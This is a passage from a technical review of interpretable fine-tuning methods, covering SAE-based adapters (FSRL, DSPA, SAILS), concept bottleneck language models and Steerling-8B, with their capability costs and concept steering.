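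The opaque matrix $W_a$ is even larger for Gemma-2-2B than for Gemma-2-9B, because the smaller model's dictionary has four times as many features. With 65,536 features and 2,304 activation entries, the matrix has 151 million numbers, nearly 6% of the model's size.

Training the adapter takes less time and memory than full fine-tuning. On the smaller model, one pass through the data took about 50 minutes and 52 GB, compared with 105 minutes and 93 GB. These figures exclude training the SAE, which already existed.

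### What the adapter kept and lost

Ferrao and colleagues compared FSRL with SimPO applied to all the weights. They trained all the weights of Gemma-2-2B themselves and used a public checkpoint from SimPO's developers for Gemma-2-9B. The last two columns below show the legibility tax and the recovery fraction, calculated from their scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and test | Start | Full SimPO | FSRL | Legibility tax | Recovery fraction |
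|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, preference loss | 6.99 | 2.19 | 2.58 | 0.39 | 92% |
| 2B, MMLU | 30.11 | 50.28 | 41.95 | 8.33 | 59% |
| 2B, TruthfulQA | 55.77 | 61.35 | 56.10 | 5.25 | 6% |
| 2B, GSM8K | 53.45 | 4.40 | 7.05 | −2.65 | 95% of the damage |
| 9B, preference loss | 6.09 | 2.74 | 2.46 | −0.28 | 108% |
| 9B, MMLU | 33.86 | 58.24 | 43.69 | 14.55 | 40% |
| 9B, TruthfulQA | 61.02 | 59.40 | 62.08 | −2.68 | not meaningful |
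| 9B, GSM8K | 75.73 | 77.78 | 0.00 | 77.78 | not meaningful |

Confinement reduced performance on the training objective little or not at all. The result shows that a few dozen features per token at one layer can fit this kind of preference data. The 108% is not evidence that FSRL is the better method, because the public checkpoint came from a separate training run with its own settings.

The starting MMLU scores are suspiciously low. The untouched models scored only 30.11 and 33.86, while random guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.9 and 60.0 for other versions of the same two models before any preference training. Training on preference pairs is also unlikely to teach a model enough facts to raise its score by 20 points. More plausibly, the starting models handled the test's format badly and SimPO happened to correct this.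 If so, the recovery fractions of 59% and 40% mostly measure how well FSRL learned the format, and they are weak evidence of the moderate loss of knowledge they seem to show.

The legibility tax on GSM8K depends heavily on the baseline. For the 2B model, the tax is negative, meaning the confined run scored higher than full SimPO, but only because full SimPO also ruined the model's mathematics. That damage was avoidable, since the public 9B checkpoint gained two points on the same test. If a better-tuned full run had kept the 2B model's starting score, the tax would have been 46 points.

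That explanation does not apply to Gemma-2-9B, where FSRL cut the GSM8K score from 75.73 to zero. Open-ended writing also collapsed on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge answers against those of a reference model. The length-corrected win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20% on the larger model and from 8.48% to 0.98% on the smaller. No developer would release a model after falls this large, but they cannot be compared with the effect of full SimPO because Ferrao and colleagues give no AlpacaEval score for it.

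In a sample answer about actors who started on Broadway, the smaller model opened with "Here'sanextensivelist" and continued without spaces, with stray bold markers and invented names. Such trouble with writing may explain why FSRL did tolerably on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which only compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed options, but worse on GSM8K and AlpacaEval, which require the model to write.

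The model might therefore score zero on GSM8K because it can no longer write out a solution, not because it has lost its mathematical ability. Ferrao and colleagues instead suggest that the features useful for preferences are entangled with those needed for reasoning. One could test the first explanation by checking whether the adapted model still gives correct final answers a higher probability than wrong ones.

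### How much of the damage comes from confinement

The training objective may explain the adapter's incoherent text. SimPO has no KL penalty, the usual penalty on distance from the starting model, and relies on a low learning rate to keep the model close. That rate was $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for full fine-tuning of Gemma-2-2B and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the adapter, 250 times higher. The two rates apply to different kinds of parameter, so the ratio is weak evidence that the adapter's rate was too high, and lowering it in preliminary runs did not make the text much more coherent. Ferrao and colleagues think that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushes style features to extreme strengths and drowns out the content. They did not test this by training a version with the penalty.

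Results from Wedgwood and colleagues fit this explanation. Quality dropped sharply at high steering strengths when they both amplified and suppressed features, but only slightly when they just suppressed features, which cannot go below zero.

An appendix to the FSRL paper gives the best evidence that training only through sparse features need not destroy a model's mathematical ability. An earlier adapter for Gemma-2-2B reached almost the same preference loss as the final one (2.60 against 2.58) but scored 44.05 on GSM8K, compared with 7.05 for the final one. The earlier adapter used a different SAE and allowed negative feature strengths. Ferrao and colleagues gave up that SAE because its features had no published labels, and the experiment does not show which of the two changes caused the 37-point drop. Since two versions of the same method differ so much, a single figure for the capability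 cost of "training through features" would be misleading.

The experiment most needs a matched opaque control, such as the same adapter with trainable output directions. If that adapter's text also degraded, the objective or the single layer would be more likely to be the cause than the readable dictionary.

The paper's closest experiment used two fixed steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B. Each was an average difference between chosen and rejected answers, one computed from raw activations and the other from SAE features. At their best strengths, the raw-activation vector lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.64, and the SAE-feature vector lowered it slightly further, to 5.39. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector lacks the capacity for this task. That goes too far, because both vectors were computed by subtraction rather than trained, and the trained constant vectors of Gröger and colleagues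 matched LoRA across 17 tasks.

The FSRL experiments also did not include a run with adapters at several layers at once. The tuning experiments tried layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the smaller model one at a time, and layer 12 gave the lowest loss. Heyman and Vandeputte found that steering with opaque vectors worked much better at every layer than at just one, so part of FSRL's drop in capability may come from steering at a single layer rather than from using labelled features.

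The total penalty in preference loss on Gemma-2-2B is 0.39, so the readable basis can account for at most that much, unless limiting the update's size and location somehow helped. There is no such limit for text quality, which is what a user would notice.

### What the readable adjustments revealed

The FSRL paper presents the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a rival to full fine-tuning. Compared with the untouched model, the adapter raised the share of active features with style or formatting labels by 155% on Gemma-2-2B and 256% on Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the share with labels about topics such as ethics, safety and honesty by 44% on the 2B model and 54% on the 9B model.

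Switching off groups of adjustments gives a better idea of which ones did the work. On the smaller model, most of the gain in preference loss depended on the style features. The larger model gives a less tidy picture:

| Adjustments switched off, Gemma-2-9B | Features in group | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.46 |
| Honesty and safety | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting | 1,889 | 3.21 |
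| Both groups | 4,807 | 4.10 |

Each style feature mattered about 5.5 times as much as each honesty or safety feature. Ferrao and colleagues used another language model to sort the features by label, and estimate that the ratio would still be about 3 if every feature wrongly placed in either group had no effect. But measured from the starting loss of 6.09, the adapter on the 9B model kept 55% of its improvement with both groups switched off, so more than half of what it learned went through other features. The finding that preference training mainly teaches style is much better supported for the 2B model than for the 9B model.

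Based on this diagnosis, the experimenters barred the style features and trained new adapters from scratch. On Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K rose from 0.00 to 18.57 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 0.20% to 5.57%, both still far below the untouched model. On Gemma-2-2B, the win rate rose from 0.98% to 2.93%, but GSM8K fell further, from 7.05 to 1.97.

They explain the difference by how central the style features are to each model. On three benchmarks, these features account for about half of the total feature strength in the untouched 2B model, but only 16–21% in the 9B model. This gap may reflect the dictionaries as much as the models. Style labels cover 23% of the 2B model's dictionary and 12% of the 9B model's, and the two dictionaries also differ fourfold in width.

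Barring a group of features did not reliably stop the model from learning the same behavior. On Gemma-2-9B the preference loss rose only from 2.46 to 2.62, so the model learned nearly as much through other features. The sample answers support this. Asked how US states got their names, the untouched model called the subject a "fascinating blend" of influences. With the style features barred, the answer began "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry". The spaces had come back, but the prose was more ornate than before. The features that the new adapter amplified most had labels about statistical notation and software terms, so a reader would not have expected this from the labels.

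### Rules short enough to read

A confined update would be easier to audit if the rule that moves the features were readable too. A prototype called ISaeRFT (Interpretable Sparse Autoencoder Representation Fine-Tuning) takes the simplest route and trains one multiplier per feature:

$$f'_i = s_i f_i$$

A multiplier of 1.5 strengthens a feature by half wherever it appears, and a multiplier of zero removes it. The multipliers are the same for every input, so the complete rule is a list of at most one number per dictionary feature. A multiplier cannot switch on an absent feature. In early runs on Gemma-2-2B, the preference loss fell within 20 training steps, and many multipliers barely changed because an inactive feature supplies no training signal.

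The prototype's developer left the most important comparison for later. An existing method called IA3 trains multipliers on a model's ordinary, unlabelled activations, and the comparison would measure what fraction of IA3's performance feature multipliers can recover with the same number of parameters. FSRL lacks this kind of matched opaque control. The comparison should take little compute, since both methods train so few parameters. The list of features is also hard to rank by importance, because features differ in how often and how strongly they activate. A large multiplier on a rare feature may matter less than a small change to a common one.

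YaPO (Bounhar and colleagues, 2026) learns sparse steering vectors to adapt a model to a particular domain. Wedgwood and colleagues mention it alongside FSRL as an example of learning directly in SAE space. A fixed vector with few non-zero entries is about as readable as an update can be, but it cannot vary with the prompt.

The method of Wedgwood and colleagues, Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (DSPA), responds to the prompt without a large trained matrix. It replaces training with counting, and it uses one SAE at an early layer to describe the prompt and another at a late layer to change the answer. From $N$ preference pairs it builds a table

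$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(q_k)\left[\rho_j(q_k, y_k^{+}) - \rho_j(q_k, y_k^{-})\right]$$

Here $g_i(q_k)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is unusually common in prompt $q_k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the share of an answer's tokens on which feature $j$ is active. A negative entry means that when prompts contain feature $i$, rejected answers tend to use feature $j$ more than chosen ones do.

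For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 most common prompt features, adds up their rows of the table and picks the 16 answer features with the lowest totals. As the model writes each token, DSPA weakens whichever of those 16 are active by a fifth of the strength of the strongest feature on that token. If the strongest feature is at 50, DSPA subtracts 10, so a chosen feature at 14 drops to 4 and one at 6 drops to zero.

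An auditor can look up why DSPA weakened a feature, which FSRL does not allow. The table is still far too large to read through. With 16,384 features in each SAE, it would have 268 million cells. Most are close enough to zero to discard, but hundreds of thousands could remain.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared DSPA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that changes all the weights. They also tested a fixed opaque direction and a fixed set of SAE features, each applied the same way to every prompt. The scores below are from MT-Bench, in which a language model marks open-ended conversations out of ten.

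| Model | Start | DPO | DSPA | Fixed opaque direction | Fixed SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 4.36 | 4.39 | 4.32 | 3.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 5.05 | 5.02 | 4.36 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 5.52 | 4.86 | 4.48 | 3.24 |

DSPA's recovery fractions are 107%, 95% and 53%. Unlike FSRL, it left the models able to write, and MMLU scores barely changed. The 53% is probably the most informative figure because it comes from Qwen3-8B, where DPO worked much better than on the Gemma models. DPO improved both measures on Qwen3-8B, and DSPA recovered 53% of its gain on MT-Bench and 39% on AlpacaEval. On the Gemma models, DPO lowered AlpacaEval scores. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned DPO only lightly, and stronger baselines on Gemma might have produced similarly low fractions.

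The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of the basis. Both methods make the same edit for every prompt, and the one using SAE features scored 0.83, 0.03 and 1.24 points lower than the one using an opaque direction. The methods also choose their edits differently, so the basis may not explain the whole difference. FSRL's fixed vectors gave the opposite result, with the feature version having the lower loss. DSPA more than made up the 0.83, 0.03 and 1.24 points by adapting its edits to the prompt. An opaque method that adapted in the same way might have done better still, but the experiment did not include one.

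Confining fine-tuning to sparse features looks better when data are scarce. With 250 preference pairs, DSPA scored 4.82 on Gemma-2-9B and 4.69 on Qwen3-8B, while DPO scored 4.10 and 4.34. Counting how often features appear takes fewer examples than adjusting billions of weights. A company that wanted to correct one habit in a model using a few hundred complaints might lose no capability by working only with readable features.

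A better SAE can also reduce the loss of capability. The SAEs in these experiments had extra training on conversations. Replacing them with the public versions lowered Gemma-2-9B's MT-Bench score from 3.48 to 3.04 under a stricter judge, but made no difference on average for Gemma-2-2B.

When Wedgwood and colleagues examined the 50 features that DSPA would weaken most, a language model classed 34 as managing the conversation, with labels such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only one of the features DSPA would weaken most concerned structure, such as lists or code, whereas FSRL relied heavily on formatting. Both methods learned from versions of UltraFeedback. The two teams defined their categories differently, which explains some of the disagreement, but the methods also act at different layers and choose features by different rules. The features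 that a confined method changes therefore show what that method did, but are only indirect evidence of what an unconstrained model would learn from the data.

### Starting from features without staying in them

SAILS (Safety Alignment via Interpretable Low-rank Subspace), Wang and colleagues' method that uses SAE features to choose LoRA's starting directions, had much better results. It beat full fine-tuning on safety on Gemma-2-9B, though this does not prove that readable fine-tuning has no downside. It also retained more capability. On a combined score from tests of reasoning and reading, SAILS reached 0.404, ordinary LoRA 0.350 and full fine-tuning 0.313. The untouched model scored 0.411, although the comparison with it is only approximate.

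The full fine-tuning baseline was weak, however. The untouched 9B model reached a safety rate of 94.2% with just a safety prompt, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning cut the capability score from 0.674 to 0.339, while SAILS scored 0.670 and ordinary LoRA scored 0.652. The drop suggests poor training settings more than a general drawback of changing all the weights.

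In its default form, SAILS also moved far from its starting directions, by an average angle of 54 degrees on Gemma-2-9B. Those directions were already blends of many features, because the settings select the top 30% of features at each chosen layer, about 4,900 from a dictionary of 16,384, and compress them into roughly 16 directions.

In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, adding the optional penalty for leaving the starting subspace cut the average angle from that subspace from 41 degrees to 10. On this narrow task, the safety rate fell from 96.8% to 95.2%, still well above ordinary LoRA's 87.6%. Wang and colleagues report no capability score for that version. A stricter test of confinement would freeze LoRA's matrix $B$ at the starting directions, train only $A$, and use a few individually labelled features in place of the mixtures.

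The safety rate is a poor measure of answer quality. The SAILS model answered a request for drug-smuggling instructions with "Who is your favorite superhero?", which is harmless but not a competent refusal. The model did not refuse everything, though. On 250 harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects, the 2B version refused 23.6%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary LoRA and 31.6% for the original model.

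### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the same features

Knowing how unconstrained training changes the features helps in judging how restrictive these methods are. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on each of four tasks: logical inference between sentences, GSM8K, refusing harmful requests, and tool calls. Chopra then used an SAE trained on the original model to compare activations before and after fine-tuning.

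The raw activations barely changed direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, never fell below 0.96. The feature strengths changed far more, especially in late layers. After training on logical inference, their similarity was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22. Chopra takes this as evidence of a large hidden change in meaning, but the SAE itself may cause some of the drop. It sets features below a threshold to zero, so a slight shift in the activation can switch them on or off. Applying a random change of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop to expect from any change of that size.

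At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the variation in how fine-tuning changed activations, depending on the task. At layer 22, the figure was 17–33%. An adapter at an early layer might therefore need only a few directions to imitate ordinary fine-tuning, while one near the output would need many more.

Those directions do not closely match the features that seem relevant to the task. For GSM8K at layer 22, Chopra listed the ten features closest to the main direction of change, and seven had labels unrelated to mathematics or to any assistant skill. Among the features that switched on or off at that layer, the largest group was about computer code, even though the task involves no programming. That group was only five of 20 features, too few to support a firm conclusion, but a developer who trained only the features that look relevant to a task might leave out some that ordinary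 fine-tuning uses.

Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual in acting mainly on early layers, because it switched 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. This evidence is weak because the method lists ten switched features for every direction of change that it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The counts therefore do not measure how many features safety training altered at each layer.

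## Making the output pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck constrains a model more than an adapter such as FSRL does, because the whole output has to come from a list of concept scores. If the list lacks something the task needs, the model either performs worse or carries the missing information in an unlabelled way.

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020, for classification. A neural network $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a second part $\psi$, usually a single linear layer, computes the answer from those scores alone:

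$$x \;\rightarrow\; \hat{c} = \phi(x) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{y} = \psi(\hat{c})$$

Each training example needs both the correct answer $y$ and a label $c_j$ for each of the $n$ concepts. Most of these models combine a loss on the answer with a loss on the concepts, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues explain in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025):

$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(c_j \mid x)$$

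Here $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors matter. With a linear $\psi$, each concept's contribution to the answer is its score times a weight. A user who spots a wrong score can correct it by hand and see how the answer changes.

### When a needed concept is missing

Suppose a developer wants to use the concepts "good food" and "friendly service" to predict from 100 restaurant reviews whether each reviewer recommends the restaurant. The reviewers recommend a restaurant when the food is good and the price is fair, regardless of service, but the developer did not think of price. The food is good in 50 reviews, and 20 of those complain about the bill, so 30 reviewers recommend the restaurant.

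If the scores contain only the information their labels describe, the best available rule is to predict a recommendation whenever the food is good. This rule is right for 80 reviews and wrong for the 20 that complain about price. An ordinary classifier could get all 100 right, so the legibility tax is 20 percentage points.

Joint training can also lead the network to score "good food" at 0.99 when the price is fair and 0.95 when it is high. Both scores are correct about the food, and the concept loss on the 20 overpriced restaurants rises only from 0.01 to 0.05. The final layer can then set its threshold at 0.97 and get every review right. The accuracy loss disappears because the "good food" score also encodes the price, an effect called leakage.

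Leakage makes explanations misleading. A user would read that the food decided each prediction. If the user changed a food score from 0.95 to 1 because the food was excellent, the prediction would flip to a recommendation even though the price was still too high.

Training the two parts separately removes the pressure that caused the leak, because the first part learns only from concept labels and the second only from true concept values. Accuracy in the example then returns to 80%. A bottleneck that loses little accuracy may therefore have either a complete list of concepts or leaky scores, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

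Debole and colleagues propose a test for leakage. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer. They then train simple classifiers to predict the answer from the least relevant concept, then from the two least relevant, and so on. They do this once with the true labels and once with the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. In the restaurant example, the gap in accuracy is zero for "friendly service" alone and 20 points once "good food" is added. The published measure uses F1 instead of accuracy, averages the gaps and rescales the result to a maximum of 1.

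They applied this and other measures to image classifiers whose concept labels came from a vision-language model instead of human experts. Across three datasets, the classifiers could often give correct answers using poor concepts, so correct answers were not a reliable sign of good concepts.

### Giving the missing information another route

A designer can also add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that reach the output alongside the concepts. In the restaurant example, one extra number could carry the price, which would restore full accuracy and let the "good food" score measure only food quality. However, part of each explanation would then be an unlabelled number.

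The ordinary training objective doesn't limit the side channel to information the concepts lack. The side channel could also carry the food quality, and the final layer could then ignore the named concepts. Accuracy would be the same either way. Any claim that a bottleneck with a side channel has a low legibility tax should therefore include the residual share. No loss of accuracy would be impressive at a residual share of 5%, but would mean very little at 90%.

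### Converting existing language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) converted pretrained models into concept bottlenecks, first for classification and then for generating text. The classifiers have no side channel, so they test the constraint fairly directly.

For each class in a dataset, Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list concepts, meaning features typical of texts in that class. The dataset of Yelp restaurant and business reviews had 248 concepts, including "Overpriced" and "Generous portion sizes". A sentence-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, then scored how well each training text matched each concept. They trained the language model and a new concept layer to reproduce these scores. Finally, they trained a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept scores.

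The table gives accuracy in percent with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. SST2 contains film reviews, AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBpedia contains 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry.

| Dataset | Concept model | Concept model with corrected labels | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| AG News | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
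| DBpedia | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The average drop in score relative to ordinary fine-tuning is 3.8 points before the correction and 0.2 after it. With Gemma-2-2B as the base model, the corrected version scored within 0.7 points of ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets and 2.3 points above it on Yelp.

However, the correction uses each training text's true class. It sets a concept's target score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed that concept under a different class. If "Overpriced" is listed under negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for it. The score then means something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". The model does not see the true class at test time, so its accuracy is genuine, but the correction recovers that accuracy by putting information about the true class into the concept labels, which is much like leakage. The 3.8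 points may be the better estimate of the accuracy lost by using this list of concepts when the scores keep their stated meaning, although some of that loss comes from the embedding model's errors.

Sun and colleagues asked human raters whether each concept matched the texts that activated it most. The corrected models averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a version of two earlier methods. This check would probably miss the problem with the correction, because the texts that most activate "Overpriced" are likely to be both overpriced and negative. Even the top texts include some mismatches. One of the top five film reviews for "Clever and unexpected humor" complains that the film treats "knees in the crotch" as inherently funny.

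Switching off a concept gives better evidence that its score affects the answer as its label suggests. When Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about overpricing.

### What writing text adds to the problem

A classifier needs only enough information to choose among a few classes, but a model that generates text needs grammar, facts and the context of the conversation to choose each word. Sun and colleagues concluded that no list of concepts could cover all this, and added an unlabelled side channel to their text-generating models. They used each dataset's class labels as the concepts, so the model for AG News had only four. Nearly everything that determined the next word had to go through the side channel.

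To stop the side channel from duplicating the concepts, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the side channel's output, while training the side channel so that the classifier could do no better than guess uniformly. This separation training made the concepts much more useful as controls. When they turned one DBpedia concept fully on and the others off, 76% of the generated texts matched it, compared with 21% without the separation training.

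They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. That model was the original Llama-3-8B, which was also the base model for all the versions below.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Concept model | Concept model without separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 84.7 | 116.2 | 59.2 |
| Yelp | 6.6 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| AG News | 12.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
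| DBpedia | 41.5 | 37.6 | 35.1 |

Sun and colleagues consider these differences harmless, because broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500. But the concept model had the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons, including those with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. On Yelp and AG News, almost all of the increase appeared without the separation training, so the cause is probably the new layers or the concept loss. On SST2, separation roughly doubled the perplexity.

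Low perplexity is also a weak sign of quality, since dull or repetitive text is easy to predict. The models wrote these samples without a prompt, so the scores don't measure how well they follow instructions or solve problems. The side channel had no size limit tied to the concepts, so it could have carried most of the model's ability outside the named concepts.

### How Steerling-8B splits its output

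Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has far more concepts and had them from the start of pretraining. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next token. The concepts sit between the last layer of the main network and the output layer. There a concept module splits the activation $h$ for each token into three parts:

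$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from 33,732 known concepts, whose labels existed before training. Each concept has a learned direction $K_i$ and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it is present. The second part, $\hat{u}$, has the same form but comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two parts leave out.

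The output layer is linear, so the raw score (or logit) for a candidate token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = L_{\text{known}} + L_{\text{disc}} + L_{\text{rem}}$$

Each term is the dot product of one part with $W_y$, the output layer's vector for that token. For the known concepts, $L_{\text{known}} = \hat{k}\cdot W_y$, and the terms for the discovered concepts and the remainder are computed the same way. Suppose the word "landlord" has a logit of 5.0. The known concepts might contribute 3.0, including 2.4 from a concept about tenancy law, while the discovered concepts contribute 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the logit for any real prediction can be broken down exactly in this way.

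The three parts always add up to exactly $h$ because the remainder is $h$ minus the other two, so even a module with random concepts would give an exact split. In normal use, the module therefore passes on the same activation it received. The constraint acts through training, which has to make the remainder small and the labels accurate.

Madsen and colleagues use several losses for this. The concept loss compares the scores with labels for each passage of text. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the model combines its scores $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each token $t$ into one probability:

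$$1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

Token scores of 0.5 and 0.2 combine to give a passage score of 0.6. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply what the correct known concepts would leave out, and an independence loss penalises overlap between the known and discovered parts. Training also randomly drops the remainder, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the model does not depend on it.

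To limit leakage, pretraining often replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels. Madsen and colleagues tested this in a smaller model by phasing the replacement out completely. Capability did not change, but the concepts fit their labels less well. A language-model judge rated the fit between each concept's label and the words it promotes on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score was about 2.6 instead of 3.7. As in the restaurant example, the benchmarks did not show that the concepts had lost much of their meaning.

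Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters in its main network, so that every output came from known or discovered concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of plausible continuations, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. Random guessing scores 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. They judged the loss too large and kept the remainder in Steerling-8B.

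### Instruction tuning with the concept losses on

After pretraining Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, its developers trained it on a further 150 billion, with more mathematics and code, in a stage they call mid-training. They then fine-tuned it on the instruction data released with *Olmo 3*, without the tool-use examples. They divided each conversation turn into passages and labelled these with the same known concepts as before.

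The concept, reconstruction and independence losses remained active during instruction tuning, with the same weight as the loss for predicting the answer. All of these losses applied only to the assistant's final answer in each training conversation. The model used its own concept scores throughout because it would have no true labels when deployed. These losses govern how the tuned model represents its answers, but they do not restrict the update to a chosen set of model weights.

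Madsen and colleagues compared the result with other open instruction-tuned models of similar size. The average below covers six tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The last two columns show how much each model's GSM8K score rose from its base version to its tuned version.

| Model | Average | GSM8K before tuning | GSM8K after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.9 | 13.1 | 29.0 |
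| Steerling-8B | 33.6 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 37.4 | 17.4 | 63.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.7 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 54.7 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 |

Steerling-8B is far behind the best of these models, but the gap does not measure its legibility tax, because most of the others had between 2 and 16 times its training compute and different data. Even LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and whose tuning recipe Madsen and colleagues adapted, differs in data and compute.

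Some of Steerling's weaknesses have known causes that have little to do with concepts. Late in pretraining, the schedule masked most of each text, and the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. Mid-training made up for much of this, raising the GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4, but a comparison model with a better pretraining run would still have an advantage.

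The gain from tuning is more useful to a developer, because it partly removes the effect of differences between the base models. Steerling gained 4.8 points on GSM8K, the smallest gain in the table. OLMo 2, the fairest comparison because Steerling's mid-training followed its recipe, gained 7.1 points. The 2.3-point difference is too small and uncertain to attribute to the concept losses, especially as the two models had different instruction data and the base and tuned scores may come from different test procedures.

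Comparing the model with an opaque version would show whether the concept module reduces capability. The opaque version would need the same diffusion network, pretraining data and instruction data, but no concept module or concept losses. Guide Labs did not train one at 8 billion parameters, although it trained both versions at smaller sizes to fit its scaling laws.

### Whether the tuned model still uses its concepts

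Instruction tuning could have moved the model's answers out of the concepts and into the remainder, since that would have been one way to fit the new data. The measurements show that this did not happen:

| Measure | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concepts and labels, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
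| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Concept contribution is the share of the logit, counting all parts as positive, that does not come from the remainder:

$$\frac{|L_{\text{known}}| + |L_{\text{disc}}|}{|L_{\text{known}}| + |L_{\text{disc}}| + |L_{\text{rem}}|}$$

By this measure, the residual share fell from 12.4% to 10.7%. But the measure groups the discovered concepts with the known ones, and training gave the discovered ones no labels. In the "landlord" example, the known concepts supplied 3.0, the discovered ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, so the concepts contributed 90%. If the known concepts had supplied only 0.5 and the discovered ones 4.0, the figure would still be 90%. The known concepts' share alone would show how much of the output has a label.

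The contribution figure also depends on the capacity of the discovered concepts. In a small ablation, giving them a full matrix of directions raised the contribution to about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the compressed matrix that Steerling uses, with no change in capability. A developer could therefore report a smaller residual share just by enlarging the matrix for these unlabelled concepts.

The independence loss rose by 85% after instruction tuning, so the known and discovered parts overlap more. This makes the split harder to interpret. If both parts carry information about tenancy law, for example, the labelled concept's contribution understates how much that subject influenced the answer, and removing the concept may not remove that influence. Madsen and colleagues are unsure of the cause, but suggest that concepts are harder to predict in conversations because the assistant's text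 may involve quite different concepts from the user's.

The unchanged concept loss offers limited reassurance because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has ten labels, a detector that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of only about 0.003.

Even with a perfect split for each answer, an auditor who wanted to list what instruction tuning changed would have to run the same prompts through the model before and after tuning and compare the concept contributions. The three parts would account exactly for any difference in a logit, but some of that difference would fall in the discovered concepts and the remainder.

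### Steering through the concepts

Each known concept has its own direction in the model, so a user can steer the model with it directly. Madsen and colleagues add the direction at the masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards. They set each concept's strength so that its largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same across concepts.

Steering the model by adding a concept direction did not work well after pretraining. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. For 72 random concepts, a language-model judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored 1.072 for presence and 0.972 for quality, while simply describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.908 and 1.588. Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the model never having encountered an added concept direction during training.

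They therefore put four short steering phases near the start of mid-training, in which they added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept. One loss trained the concept module to detect the concept, and another trained the output layer to favour words typical of it. To measure the effect of these phases, they ran a 10-billion-token version of mid-training with and without them. With the phases, MMLU rose from 37.0 to 38.4 and GSM8K fell from 43.1 to 41.5, while the average over five benchmarks went from 52.0 to 51.9. The quality of steered text improved from 0.989 to 1.139, and the concept score rose slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244.

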